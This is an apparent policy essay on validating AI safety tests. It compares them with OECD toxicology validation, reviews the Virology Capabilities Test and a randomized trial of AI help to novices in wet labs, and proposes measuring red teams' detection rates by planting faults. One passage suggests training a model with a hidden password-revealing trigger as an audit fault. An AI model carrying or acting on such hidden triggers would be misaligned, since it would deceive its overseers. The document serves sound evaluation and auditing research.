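A safe harbour can also expire. A legislature might protect firms for three years if they use a named test, and extend the protection only if an independent study supports the test. Firms would lose some certainty, but under a permanent safe harbour they would have no reason to fund a study that might end their protection. Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of safe harbour that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors if they follow established best practices.

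The strictest option is to have an independent body qualify each test before its results count as proof. This takes years and needs steady funding, but regulators already do it for chemicals.

### How toxicologists qualify a test

Regulators who want to replace an animal test such as the LD50 need to know that the new method is at least as informative. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) describes a modular approach, which European researchers helped to develop, with seven kinds of evidence:

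1. Definition: the developers explain what the test measures, why it matters for the harm in question, how to run the test and how to interpret the result.
2. Repeatability within a laboratory: one laboratory tests the same substances several times.
3. Transfer: another laboratory learns the method from the written protocol and some training.
4. Agreement between laboratories: usually at least three laboratories test the same substances under code, so that nobody knows which is which. Toxicologists call this a ring trial.
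5. Predictive capacity: researchers compare the results with known effects in people or animals, and count how many harmful substances the test catches and how many harmless ones it clears.
6. Range of use: the developers state which substances the test works for. Some tests can identify harmful substances but cannot clear harmless ones, or the reverse.
7. Performance standards: a list of reference substances and a minimum accuracy allow others to check similar tests more quickly.

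Researchers can gather this evidence in any order. *Validation of Toxicogenomics-Based Test Systems* recommends the modular approach for tests that measure the activity of many genes at once, and warns that a strict sequence could delay improvements because the technology changes so quickly. AI evaluation also changes quickly, so a strict sequence could delay improvements there too.

*Validation of in vitro methods for human cytochrome P450 enzyme induction* describes a ring trial in which six laboratories tested 13 chemicals for their effect on liver enzymes. The European Commission's validation centre bought the chemicals, coded them and analysed the results, though it also served as two of the six laboratories. The OECD issued a guideline on the same effect in 2026, according to Slankster-Schmierer's *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (2026).

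Ring trials often reveal problems that the developers had missed. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a target of 80% agreement between laboratories, or at least 20 chemicals out of 24. In a trial of one test for hormone-like effects, laboratories agreed on only 14 out of 26, and work on the test stopped. In another trial, laboratories ordered the same plastic dishes from the same supplier, but cells stuck to some of them, probably because the supplier sterilised dishes for the American market differently. In a third, an experienced laboratory had added its own step to the protocol, which made its cells less sensitive.

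Adopting a test can take longer than the experiments. For one test on fish cells, the experiments took less than two years, and the OECD adopted the method five years later. *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* argues that a full ring trial is not always necessary, particularly if only one laboratory will use the method. Jacobs and colleagues insist on ring trials for tests that regulators in many countries must accept. Their argument is stronger for a legal duty that covers many firms, because a firm's result should not depend on which tester it hires.

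Toxicology is an imperfect model. The OECD acknowledges that its guidelines are largely based on older tests that regulators accepted without formal validation. The animal results used as the benchmark also vary when researchers repeat the studies, as *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* discusses. Funding is also short, and the OECD's *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* calls for more public money, including for independent peer review. Private sponsors pay for a growing share of the work, and Jacobs and colleagues see conflicts of interest as the main challenge with private funding.

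Two of the OECD's policies would suit AI testing. It recommends reviewing a test's status from time to time and whenever new findings raise doubts. It also declines to adopt a guideline that requires a unique patented instrument or process, partly to prevent a monopoly. The guidance is under revision, and ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* says the revision will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

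### The same steps for a test of biological help

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks AI models to solve practical problems in virology experiments. Developers use it to help judge whether a model could assist someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

| Step | Done by December 2026 | Still missing |
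|---|---|---|
| Definition | Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions | An agreed score that should lead to a decision |
| Repeatability | Multiple-choice answers make scoring easy to repeat | A standard figure for how much a model's score varies between runs |
| Transfer | Several developers and an outside research team have used the test | A check that they all ran it in the same way |
| Agreement between testers | No ring trial appears to have taken place | Several testers scoring the same coded models |
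| Predictive capacity | Active Site, a non-profit, ran a laboratory trial of AI help | Trials of models with different VCT scores |
| Range of use | Developers have stated some limits | Evidence on expert users and on AI agents |
| Performance standards | None appear to exist | Reference models and a minimum accuracy |

The definition is clear as long as it isn't extended to dangerous help, which is a broader idea. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the VCT measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes between what a model can do, how much it improves people's performance, and whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could score high on the VCT and still refuse every dangerous request.

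Repeatability matters when scores are close. On a related test about human pathogens, the five leading models in the Beam report were within one percentage point of each other. Without knowing how much a score changes from run to run, a reader can't tell whether their ranking reflects a real difference. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends having a program check answers where possible, because human and AI graders are more subjective.

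In a ring trial, a coordinator could give several testers coded versions of the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a technique that removes much of a model's hazardous knowledge while largely preserving its general abilities. Versions from before and after the removal could take the place of toxicology's reference chemicals.

The best evidence on prediction comes from the Active Site trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in 2025, the novices worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core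 tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on a set of tests that included the VCT as novices with only the internet. Experts overestimated the effect too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, and among the 17 virologists it was 40%. Virologists can judge whether a question is realistic, but their judgment is weak evidence that the answers predict what happens in a laboratory.

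AI may still have helped people in the trial. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they also tended to get further through the other tasks. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate more than half the time.

The trial also measured the effect of AI models, not the accuracy of the VCT. Researchers would have to run trials on models with different VCT scores to find out whether a higher score means more real help. Participants in this trial could switch between models from three companies, so nobody can match an outcome to a single model's score.

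METR proposes a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse, which excludes models that anyone can download and keep.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. A 2026 model recommended the right ones, so the 2025 result is little reassurance about the models of December 2026.

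The VCT is probably useful in fewer cases now that models have improved. Companies used to treat scores below human experts' as a sign that a model was not dangerous. Models now beat experts on most such tests. A low score may still be reassuring, but a high score does not show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The trial is also limited, because it covered only novices. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

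### Checking the tester

Toxicologists check laboratories as well as tests. According to *How to facilitate the implementation of 3D models in China*, a laboratory that adopts one skin-irritation test should first show its proficiency on ten chemicals. The equivalent check for penetration testers and red teams is to plant faults and count how many the testers find.

Suppose an independent checker plants 20 faults in a copy of a company's system and the testers find 14. Their detection rate is 14 / 20, or 70%. With so few faults, luck could have changed the result a good deal. A standard formula for the 95% interval is

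(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted faults and *z* is 1.96. For 14 out of 20, it gives a range from about 48% to 85%.

| Faults planted | Faults found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 80 | 56 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Even the smallest check can expose a very poor tester, but showing that a tester is very good takes more planted faults. To demonstrate the fuel-tank rule's 95% detection rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to find 59 out of 59 planted faults, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

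The interval does not account for the possibility that planted faults are easier to find than real ones. If 10 of the 20 planted faults were easy and 10 were hard, the testers might have found all the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. If only a fifth of real faults are easy, testers working at the same rates would find 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52% of them.

A checker could plant faults in an AI model by training it to reveal a harmless password in response to certain unusual requests. Some copies should have no planted fault, so that the checker can count false alarms, just as EPA's evaluators include a tank that doesn't leak. Testers learn from each check, so the checker would have to pay for new faults every time. Testers may also work harder if they know they are being checked, so the checker should hide the check among ordinary jobs.

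A law could require every test report to include the tester's latest detection rate and its uncertainty interval. A customer who received a clean report would then know whether the testers usually find half of the faults or nearly all of them.

### Whether more prescription makes a better law

Researchers disagree about how much of a test the rules should specify. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process but would let auditors choose the methods and measures. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists questions for checking a red-team scenario, including whether its objective is concrete, measurable and realistic.

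*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) is more favorable to standards, crediting them with turning red teaming into "a governed measurement discipline". Standards can improve the records of who ran a test and what the company did about the result, but a team can keep excellent records of a test that misses most faults.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring national AI policies from 1 to 5 on each of 25 criteria, one of which is red teaming and auditing. Rules that set out specific methods and scenarios get the top score for red teaming. The framework also covers whether testers have enough independence and access, and whether a bad result leads to repairs.

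A few older testing rules are enough to show that a law can specify a test's method in detail and still require a bad test. The rules for California's furniture, Europe's cars and New York's hiring software all did this, and all three produced misleading results. Vague rules, such as the FTC's on penetration tests, have also done badly. The fuel-tank rule avoided both extremes by specifying the required performance instead.

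Raising a country's red teaming score from 2 to 5 would add only 0.12 points to its overall score, because red teaming is one of five criteria in a category worth 20% of the total and so counts for 4%. Prabhakar and colleagues also give separate credit for keeping policies up to date. They acknowledge that the framework scores documents rather than results, and that it still needs to be tested for reliability and validity.

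A government could still raise its score by writing today's red-teaming methods into law. The framework would remove that incentive if it gave the top score only to laws that require testers to report how many planted faults they find and that set a date for reviewing the method.
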